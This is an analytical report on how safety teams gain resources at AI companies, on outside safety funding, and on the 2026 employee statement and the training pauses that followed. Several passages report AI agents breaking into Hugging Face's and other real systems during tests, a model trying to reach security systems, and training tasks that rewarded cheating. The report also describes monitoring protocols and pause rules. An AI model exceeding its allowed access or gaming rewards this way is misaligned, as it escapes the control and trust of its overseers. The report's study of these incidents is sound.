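Deng and colleagues report in their review that Responsible AI work has become more professional since 2023. More companies have specialised posts and routine fairness tests, and some count good documentation toward employees' performance goals. The review also describes a study by Vaast (2025), who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people in the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously, and a change in who took part can't explain this result.

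However, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give Responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Even the most recent studies find that Responsible AI teams are short of staff and time. Companies seem to have created more jobs in this area without giving the people in them much more power.

Money may also be a bigger obstacle than the earlier interviews suggested. For *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people in Switzerland between June and September 2024, and economic problems came up most often. Many companies had no separate budget for Responsible AI or underestimated how long the work would take. One interviewee said it wouldn't last without a decision and support from the top. Several interviewees were consultants, who may hear more about budgets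 than employees do because they have to ask clients for money.

Another 2025 study, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, casts some doubt on how willing product teams are. Its researchers spent several months in 2023 observing meetings and interviewing staff at a technology organisation. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but found that staff's resistance and lack of engagement were a more pressing problem. The study covers only one organisation. Still, people may agree politely when a colleague asks for help and show their doubts only in their own team's meetings.

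Better tools alone won't overcome such resistance. In the literature review *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster (2025) listed limited power to act and organisational culture among four common barriers. Technical approaches addressed only some of the levels at which these barriers operate.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a bank is about to launch an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about loans. Its Responsible AI team suspects the assistant makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English. The team wants two engineers for three months and a three-week test before launch. The example is invented, but most of the tactics come from the interviews.

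The team first asks an engineer who works on the assistant whether the bank's existing software can run the test, and whose opinion matters on the product team. Dave, the interviewee who later left his company, used to ask about this before presenting any results.

The team next goes to a compliance lawyer. If the lawyer says the test is a legal requirement, the team has almost won. But the lawyer might worry about collecting data on customers' ethnicity, so the team proposes to compare conversations by language, which the bank already records. Some staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues used language and region in the same way. The team then goes to the product manager, who controls the launch date, and finally to the executive who can lend it two engineers.

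To get its number, the team checks 500 trial conversations in each language. The assistant gives a wrong answer in 2% of the English conversations and 6% of the Spanish ones. The bank expects 40,000 Spanish conversations a month, so the four-point difference means 1,600 extra wrong answers. If one in ten leads to a complaint that costs $150 to handle, the bank loses $24,000 a month. The team also describes a customer who asked in Spanish whether she could repay her loan early. The assistant told her she could do so for free, but the bank charges a fee.

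At $250,000 a year each, two engineers cost $125,000 for three months. The product manager replies that every week of delay would cost the bank another $50,000. After bargaining, the team settles for one week.

| | First request | Agreed version |
|---|---|---|
| Two engineers for three months | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Delay to the launch | $150,000 (three weeks) | $50,000 (one week) |
| Total cost | $275,000 | $175,000 |
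| Months of avoided complaints needed to cover it | 11.5 | 7.3 |

The last row assumes that the engineers close the whole gap between the languages. It also leaves out the harm to customers who never complain, which may be the team's real reason for asking.

To cut the delay to one week, the team tests only the ten most common questions and agrees to spread less urgent fixes over the next two releases. It also gives up on permanent posts, so the engineers will go back to their old jobs after three months. In return, the product manager agrees before the test begins to a pass mark that gives the engineers a target and commits the product team to a result. If the error rate in Spanish is more than one percentage point above the rate in English, human staff will answer loan questions in Spanish until the engineers have fixed the problem.

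The request can still fail after everyone has agreed to it. If the product manager is enthusiastic but doesn't name the engineers or set a date, that is an early warning. The bank might also schedule the test after announcing the launch, when the results can no longer change anything. Or the engineers might be assigned to the test while their managers still judge them by how many new features they finish.

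Other signs appear later. The product team may repeatedly postpone a fix to the next release, or choose a crude patch, such as blocking every question that contains the word "fee". One company in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues added a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems. A reorganisation could also replace the product manager with someone who has never heard of the agreement. In all these cases, the bank could truthfully say that it had tested its assistant.

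Ideally, the bank would require the test before every release, so that the team no longer had to bargain for it. At some of the companies Ahlawat and colleagues studied, such reviews were optional at first and became compulsory with leaders' support.

### How much carries over to safety research

Safety researchers at a frontier company may not need to convince the founders that AI is dangerous, because some founders have said so for years. Researchers can appeal to those statements. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that if a chief executive writes to staff about rigour and quality, Responsible AI staff can present their work as a way to achieve both. Another found it easier to bring up Responsible AI after the company added attention to users to its official values. Researchers at a company whose stated mission is to develop AI safely can make a much stronger argument of this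 kind.

If product teams elsewhere mostly agreed and still didn't act, sympathetic founders may not be enough either. OpenAI, which was neither small nor united by late 2023, had a co-founder helping to lead its Superalignment team, yet managers refused the team's requests for computing power.

Professed concern may even make leaders complacent. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that ethical problems rarely surfaced there because it was "well-managed", although academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Leaders who think their company is more careful than others could make the same mistake about safety.

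The findings apply least well to long-term safety research. A team that wants chips for an experiment has no launch to delay, and it has to persuade a research leader instead of a product manager. The studies by Rakova et al. and Ahlawat et al. both excluded people who did only research, the employees whose position is most like a safety researcher's. Arguments from product quality are also weaker when most of a project's benefits would go to people outside the company.

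Attaching a request to a change that is already happening could still work. For example, when OpenAI restricted its Astra model, a safety team with experiments ready to run might have claimed some of the computing power that this freed.

The interviews are a better guide to safety testing before a release. Some of the staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues worked on generative AI. They said their companies had known before launch about certain problems that later dominated the news, but hadn't made fixing them a priority. Frontier companies face the same kind of deadlines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds little evidence that anyone checks whether these companies comply with their own safety frameworks, which would make decoupling hard to detect. The paper discusses internal audit as a remedy. A company's own auditors would check its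 controls across the whole organisation.

The interviews also suggest that the priority OpenAI gave safety projects after the events of summer 2026 may not last, because the extra power staff gain in a crisis is usually temporary. A safety team in this position would probably do better to ask for a fixed share of research computing and a compulsory review than for a larger budget that leaders can reconsider next quarter.

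## Company and staff money for outside research

A persuaded insider can also support safety research by paying people outside the company to do it. An executive who approves a grant doesn't have to take chips from another team or delay a launch, and an employee who gives away their own money needs nobody's approval. This avoids the bargaining over computing power that defeated OpenAI's Superalignment team. But the researchers come to depend on funders who have a stake in the results.

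### Grants, fellowships and joint funds

One of the largest funds for outside alignment research is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. OpenAI later added $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The fund totals £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Microsoft also pledged money, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but UK AISI gives an amount only for OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic contribute computing power, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports.

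The first 60 grants were chosen from more than 800 applications. LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including when a system should forget what it has learned. Companies do little theoretical work of this kind themselves.

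Frontier companies also fund outside research jointly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and in October 2023 they and several charitable donors set up a fund of just over $10 million (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). The fund's second round of grants gave more than $5 million to 11 groups, including Apollo Research, which is developing monitors that look for signs of scheming in AI agents' behaviour (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). In June 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on how large numbers of AI agents behave together (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026).

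These three funds total about $56 million, including government and charity contributions. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every 27 hours.

Companies also pay individual researchers. Anthropic offers its fellows $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 over a four-month fellowship. Not all of this money funds safety research. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that the programme once focused only on AI safety and now has five tracks, including reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems.

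OpenAI's first safety fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and provides a stipend, computing support and mentors. The company announced it hours after the *New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its own safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). A fellowship takes longer than a few hours to arrange, but OpenAI could have timed the announcement to soften the news. A company that pays outsiders while cutting its own teams may be giving safety research less support overall.

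Some grants consist of a company's own products. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that releases models for anyone to download, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The credits probably cost the company less than their face value, and they bring researchers to its product.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could outspend all of these programmes. Its interest in the company was valued at about $167 billion at the end of 2025 in a tax filing that the *New York Times* obtained in December 2026. The newspaper's report, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), ranks the foundation as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion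 in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the total into about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares.

The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of those assets. This low percentage is a poor guide to its future giving, because the foundation started the year with only $14 million on hand and received its stake through a restructuring that ended in October. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million in grants to 208 community organisations in December 2025. That leaves about half a million dollars for everything else, so hardly any of the money can have gone to safety research.

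The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since grown quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, says the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and has paid out several hundred million. OpenAI had said the foundation would spend at least $1 billion within a year on life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". In October 2026 the foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

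The OpenAI Foundation has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, which it describes as practical technical ways to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. That could include safety research. The foundation's summary gives one total for both programmes, so it doesn't show how much safety research might get, but 1% of the commitment would be more than four times the three joint funds combined.

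### Employees' shares

Staff at AI companies could also give far more than the joint funds do. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees own shares. Most of this money will arrive only when they can sell their shares, which is hard while the company is private. Anthropic staff had one chance to sell in 2026, through a $6 billion offer to buy their shares. One percent of that would provide $60 million for safety research. A public listing would be a much bigger chance to sell.

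Outside researchers already plan around these sales. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder. Stan forecasts new funding of $40 billion a year and says that it depends on two companies' share listings. The amount would shrink if share prices fell, and the donors also support other causes, such as global health and animal welfare.

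### Inside and outside research compared

Researchers inside a company have better access to models and more computing power than outside researchers. OpenAI (2026) gives its fellows credits to use its models but no access to internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows mainly work with public models and tools. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, the Anthropic fellows' $15,000 a month would keep about eight chips running around the clock, which is enough to study a small model but far too little to train a frontier one.

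Many research questions need neither. OpenAI accepts that companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, and that outside work would matter most if today's main methods stop working as AI advances. A company organised around those methods may be slow to look for alternatives.

Companies can also move faster. OpenAI gave safety projects priority within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. By contrast, Google DeepMind and its partners invited proposals in June 2026, closed applications in August and promised decisions in the autumn. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which sets out the terms of that call, checking whether a foreign institution qualifies for American charitable money can take up to 90 days.

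Outside researchers usually have more freedom to publish because they don't need a company's lawyers to clear their papers. More than 80% of Anthropic's earlier fellows produced papers. But closer access tends to bring more conditions. OpenAI, for example, has rules on disclosure and publication for the outside assessors who work inside the company.

A grant that a company has already paid can survive a change in its priorities, whereas a company can close an internal team, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team within a year of forming it. Future grants are less certain. UK AISI said it would open another round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. The companies' AI Safety Fund lost its administrator when the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Meridian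 had run the fund independently, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Forum, which is the companies' own body, now manages the fund directly.

### How money can affect research

Funders can influence which questions researchers study, even if they never suppress a result. A researcher who wants a grant renewed may avoid questions whose answers would embarrass the funder, and a funder may prefer applicants whose questions it already likes. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, the company gave grants in August 2026 to 14 outside projects to test, challenge and build on policy ideas it had published in April. The grantees are free to disagree with those ideas, but OpenAI chose them as the starting point.

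The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest, because nearly all its wealth depends on OpenAI's value. If research it paid for led to a law that cut that value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.67 billion, more than the total of all the grants it approved in the past eight months.

The best measurements of industry's influence on academic AI research cover resources. A 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson compared companies with universities, and Eastwood reports its main findings in *Study*. About 70% of people with doctorates in AI took jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Industry's models were on average 29 times larger than universities' models, and 91% of the leading benchmarks came from industry. In 2021, American government agencies outside the Defense Department gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research,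 the same amount Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Company spending has risen sharply since then, so the gap in computing power is probably wider now.

These figures show who can afford to do which research, but they don't show that company money changed anyone's conclusions. Thompson and Ahmed describe how differences in what researchers can afford could affect their conclusions. Academics who compete on industry's benchmarks may adopt its idea of what counts as progress. Checking a company's model for unfairness may require building another model to compare it with, and few universities can pay for that. Drug research is different because universities can look for new drug targets at a reasonable cost and leave the expensive clinical trials to companies.

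Two other critics, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco-funded research delayed agreement that smoking was harmful, often by what it emphasised rather than by false results. The comparison shows how honest researchers can end up serving a funder's interests, but it is weak evidence that this has happened in AI safety, where companies pay people to look for dangers in their products and some of their leaders warn the public about those dangers.

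In *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, Varma (2026) argues more broadly that companies steer science by rewarding the work they like. Varma notes that American federal spending on research and development fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022. But 1964 was near the peak of Moon programme spending, so almost any later year would look low by comparison, and the figures cover all of science.

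A direct test of the influence of company money would compare the conclusions of researchers who took it with those of researchers who studied the same question without it. Strauss and colleagues compared institutions instead in their 2025 count. Industry influence could explain why universities neglected research on risky uses of AI almost as much as companies did, but academics may just prefer technical problems.

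### Will donors fund a company's critics?

Employee donations raise a similar problem, which one critic described in early 2026. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good, made AI safety one of its main causes. Some of its supporters joined AI companies and became rich as those companies grew. They are now likely to donate to safety groups, including groups that evaluate their employers.

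The critic expects these donors to favour work compatible with their company's success, such as model evaluations and alignment research, and to give less to groups that want to halt AI development or put companies under binding outside control. Donors wouldn't need to coordinate for this to happen, because they share colleagues, sources of information, charity advisers and a financial interest. Hiring adds to the effect, since people who think a company should not exist rarely apply to work there.

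Donors could shift the balance of outside research without changing any group's findings. Suppose two groups have equal budgets, and one tests models for companies while the other argues for legal limits on them. If donors increase the first group's budget by 30% a year and the second's by 10%, the second group's share of their combined budget falls from 50% to about 30% in five years.

Mistakes of this kind would also be hard to notice. A charity that distributes malaria nets can estimate how many lives it saves, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a research group has prevented. Donors therefore rely on experts, many of whom work at AI companies or at groups that those companies' staff support.

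The critic concedes several points. Anthropic's employees disagree with one another, and some may fund work hostile to the company, as some drug company employees do. Governments and foundations with no ties to effective altruism are spending more on AI safety, which could reduce the influence of company wealth. Funders such as Coefficient Giving may also have safeguards against conflicts of interest that the critic doesn't know about.

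The critic also made predictions that others can check within five years. If the worry is right, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of what AI safety nonprofits receive, and groups that recommend binding limits will grow more slowly than average. The worry is wrong if more than half the money comes from outside the industry and the research leads to binding constraints on Anthropic. The critic had no figures for how much of the funding currently comes from each source, so someone would have to find those first.

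Slow growth among the companies' critics wouldn't prove that owning shares had influenced donors, who might sincerely think that evaluations do more good. Comparing these donors with others who hold similar views about AI but own no shares in an AI company would be more revealing. The July 2026 letter from frontier companies' employees is some evidence against the strongest version of the argument, because the tools it called for could slow their own employers. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than funding a group that could reduce the value of one's shares.

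### Grant terms that protect independence

Funders can reduce these problems through the terms of their grants, but most of the protections cost them money or control.

| Term | What it prevents | What it costs the funder |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts choose the projects | Favouring friendly researchers | Control over topics |
| Several funders pay into one pool | One company ending the programme alone | Some of the credit, and time to agree terms |
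| Payment for the whole project at the start | Threats to renewal after a bad result | The chance to stop a failing project |
| Researchers own their results and publish without approval | Suppression or delay | Any exclusive benefit, and possibly its reputation |
| Cash instead of product credits | Dependence on the funder's own tools | More money, and fewer new users |
| Continued model access whatever the findings | Cutting off critics | Staff time and some security risk |

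The Alignment Project uses the first two. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals it received, and OpenAI says that its money didn't influence the selection. In their call for proposals, Google DeepMind and its partners usually let researchers keep their intellectual property. They also ask applicants to show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem, which directs money toward research that companies have little reason to do.

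Other terms of that call give researchers less security. Schmidt Sciences, the charity that manages it, normally pays for long projects one year at a time and doesn't guarantee later years. This protects its budget. If a funder makes ten two-year grants of $500,000 each and three of the projects fail in the first year, it saves $750,000, or 15% of the total, by not renewing them. Paying everything at the start would lose that saving, but no grantee would have to worry about how the funder would judge the first year's results. Schmidt Sciences does pay several years in advance for some posts when a university's rules require it.

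The call also excludes lobbying and any research focused on advocating a specific policy or law. American law restricts how charities can pay for lobbying, so the exclusion isn't necessarily an attempt to protect companies. But a researcher who finds that AI agents are dangerous in large numbers would need other funding to argue for a law limiting them.

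## Collective pressure from staff, and what companies did next

A company can ignore one worried researcher, but refusing a large group may be risky if they could all leave. Staff at AI companies have jointly pressured their employers several times. In July 2026, more than a thousand of them signed a statement about the pace of AI development. Within five weeks, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that they had paused some of their training.

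### Why researchers have bargaining power

Very few people can do the most valuable work at a frontier company. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay from early 2025, a venture capitalist repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. That number had since grown, but the best researchers still earned $5 million or more a year, and training new researchers to doctoral level takes years. The essay also suggests that researchers hear more criticism than executives do and that pride is less likely to stop them from changing their minds.

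Suppose 20 researchers ask for a change that would cost their company $50 million. Managers think there is a 30% chance that all 20 will leave if the company refuses, and that each departure would cost $10 million in delays and recruitment. Refusing would then cost an average of $60 million (0.3 × 20 × $10 million), so the company does better to agree. If only one researcher made the request, refusing would cost an average of $3 million, and the company would do better to refuse. This invented example shows why staff gain by acting together.

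Brookings also describes the limits of this power. Leaders control the budgets, and perhaps no employee can stop a release alone. When people resign, others take their places, often with similar ideas.

A larger pool of candidates would weaken researchers' position. If each departure in the example cost $5 million, refusing would cost an average of $30 million, and the company would refuse. Safety researchers may already be in this position, because losing them is less likely to delay a product than losing the people who train models.

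AI systems are also taking over some of the staff's work. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). For now, this may make the people who direct AI agents more valuable, since each of them gets more done. But a walkout would do little harm to a company that had automated most of its research, so staff may not keep their bargaining power for long.

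Owning shares gives employees a reason to avoid anything that hurts the company. Dawn reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026. An employee who owned a hundred-thousandth of it would have shares worth $9.65 million, and would lose nearly $1 million if a slowdown cut the company's value by a tenth. But wealth can also make people bolder, because someone who has already sold their shares can afford to resign.

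### Earlier protests

In 2018 several thousand Google employees asked the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and to promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025.

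OpenAI's staff used their power most forcefully in November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors left. Staff also had a financial stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The revolt didn't help safety research, and most of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power got worse afterwards.

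In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI risks. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism, create an anonymous way to report concerns, and protect staff who went public when other channels failed. The signatories had little leverage because there were few of them and many had already left. The companies didn't adopt the full list, although California passed a law in 2025 that protects some whistleblowers at frontier companies.

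### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers during a test. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day and passed 1,200 the following afternoon.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, along with Google's head of AI safety and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Mark Chen, who helps divide up OpenAI's computing power, also signed.

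akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the first day's list, which had 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. OpenAI had more than 4,000 employees, so at most about 8% signed, compared with more than 90% in the 2023 revolt. Some signatories were recruiters or sales staff, whom a company can replace more easily than researchers. Just under a quarter signed anonymously, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may make people warier of signing the next letter by name.

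The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signatories feared that this could speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results.

The workers didn't ask any company to slow down immediately, or to give safety research more staff, money or computing power. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

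The staff also didn't threaten to leave. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI was arguing for a different approach that same week, so its position changed more. Because the employers supported the statement, it was closer to a joint appeal than to a protest.

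### Why agreement wasn't enough

The statement's premise is that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The table uses invented scores to show how a company's leaders might rate each outcome, considering both business and safety.

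| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races, with unworried leaders | 4 | 2 |
| Company races, with worried leaders | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Unworried leaders race whatever the rival does, because racing scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if it races. If both companies have such leaders, each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had slowed down. Worried leaders subtract 1.5 points for the danger their own racing adds. They prefer to slow down if the rival does (3 against 2.5) but still race if it doesn't (0.5 against 0). If the chance that the rival slows down is p, slowing down scores 3p on average and racing scores 2.5p + 0.5(1 − p), so slowing down is better only when p is above one half.

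Persuading leaders can therefore matter even if they keep racing. A reliable way to check what rivals are doing could be enough to make worried leaders slow down, but it would make no difference to unworried ones. Tools for pacing development would probably have to include such checks.

The list of signatories is sobering for anyone hoping to increase support for safety research by persuading influential staff. Many of the people most worth persuading already agreed that AI might develop too fast, and they said their agreement wasn't enough. But competition is a weaker excuse for not funding safety research than for not slowing down. A company can move 2% of its research chips to a safety team without an international agreement, and several of the signatories had enough authority to propose this immediately.

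Critics made a similar point about the request itself. The AI Daily Brief newsletter lists complaints that the companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors, that the signatories were naive about China, and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei had argued that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

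On 12 September, Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all backed slower AI development. Within two days President Trump had rejected the idea, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation.

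Companies that coordinate without the government also take a legal risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm their paying subscribers. Amodei wanted the government to exempt such cooperation from antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules behind such an exemption (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

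### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced its main measures, including the two-week training pause, on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the paused large training run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold for longer.

The company also accepted the 20% overhead of broader monitoring, which had previously focused on the work it considered riskiest. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which models use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest public model at the time. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. In the most serious cases, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

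OpenAI also began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training its most capable models, and required stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended. It was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This extra computing power was the closest of the August measures to an increase in support for safety research. But OpenAI did not say how much it was adding, so outsiders can check even less than they could with its 2023 computing pledge.

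Some evidence suggests that the alignment work had results. In tests modelled on the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to get into the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so much of the work must have started before August.

The direct cost of investigating the break-in was small for a company of OpenAI's size. Experts estimated that the investigation used $4 million to $15 million of computing power (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Even the higher figure is 0.3% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on research computing in 2024. The delays to training probably cost the company more.

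### What the other companies did

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed its own pauses. It had stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

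Anthropic had made larger changes in the spring. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The company froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including some tasks that rewarded models for cheating.

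Meta declined to comment on the statement and Google didn't immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Neither company had announced a training pause by early September, when Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading company to announce one in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

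| Company | Signatories on the first day | Response to the statement | Training pauses disclosed by 2 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Endorsed it | Several weeks for higher-risk reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI | 330 | Endorsed it and helped with the wording | Two weeks for models nearing release, and longer for the largest run |
| Google | 191 | No immediate comment | None |
| Meta | 62 | Declined to comment | None |

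The companies with the most signatories were the ones known to have paused. This is consistent with staff pressure working, but four companies are too few to show much. OpenAI and Anthropic were also responding to break-ins by their own models, though such incidents may not fully explain the difference, because Axios wrote that every major AI company had reported cyber incidents that summer. Google and Meta may also have paused some work without announcing it.

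### Did the statement cause the pauses?

Some people in the industry thought so. Nolan reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who had signed the statement, asked on social media whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story".

The dates make it unlikely that the statement caused OpenAI's first pause. By 30 July, two days after the statement appeared, Altman had already said that the break-in had forced the company to pause training. *Path to Astra* also attributes the two-week pause to the break-in. Discussions among staff preparing the statement could have influenced OpenAI's leaders before it was published, but the break-in is the simpler explanation.

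OpenAI had also paused work over safety before the statement existed. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company cut off internal access to a model that had behaved unexpectedly. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

OpenAI's own rules, rather than staff pressure, explain much of what it did with Astra. On 7 August the company concluded that it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability. Its framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Staff may still have had some influence. The rule was first published in 2023 and may reflect what safety staff argued for years earlier, and leaders under less pressure might have interpreted the test results more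 generously.

Companies also faced pressure from government. In the two months before the statement, the Trump administration had suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, so a company that released a dangerous model could expect the government to intervene. Members of Congress were also calling for new safety measures. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website discusses one proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act.

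Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, while another investor defended the warnings.

The best argument for staff power comes from Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the AI safety group, who told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety or ethics staff had recently left, including the head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, OpenAI paused partly because it feared losing researchers, even though nobody threatened to quit in the statement. But he was an outside observer, and no resignation figures support his claim.

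The measures themselves also provide some clues, because each cause would tend to produce a different response.

| Possible cause | What it would probably lead to | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| The break-ins | Better-sealed test environments and more monitoring | Both OpenAI and Anthropic did this |
| A capability threshold | Restrictions on the model that might have crossed it | OpenAI restricted Astra until its safeguards were ready |
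| Government pressure | Limited releases and early notice to officials | OpenAI told the administration that it would delay Astra |
| Staff pressure | Steps toward coordinated pacing, as the signatories had asked | Both companies endorsed the idea, and their leaders called for slower development in September |

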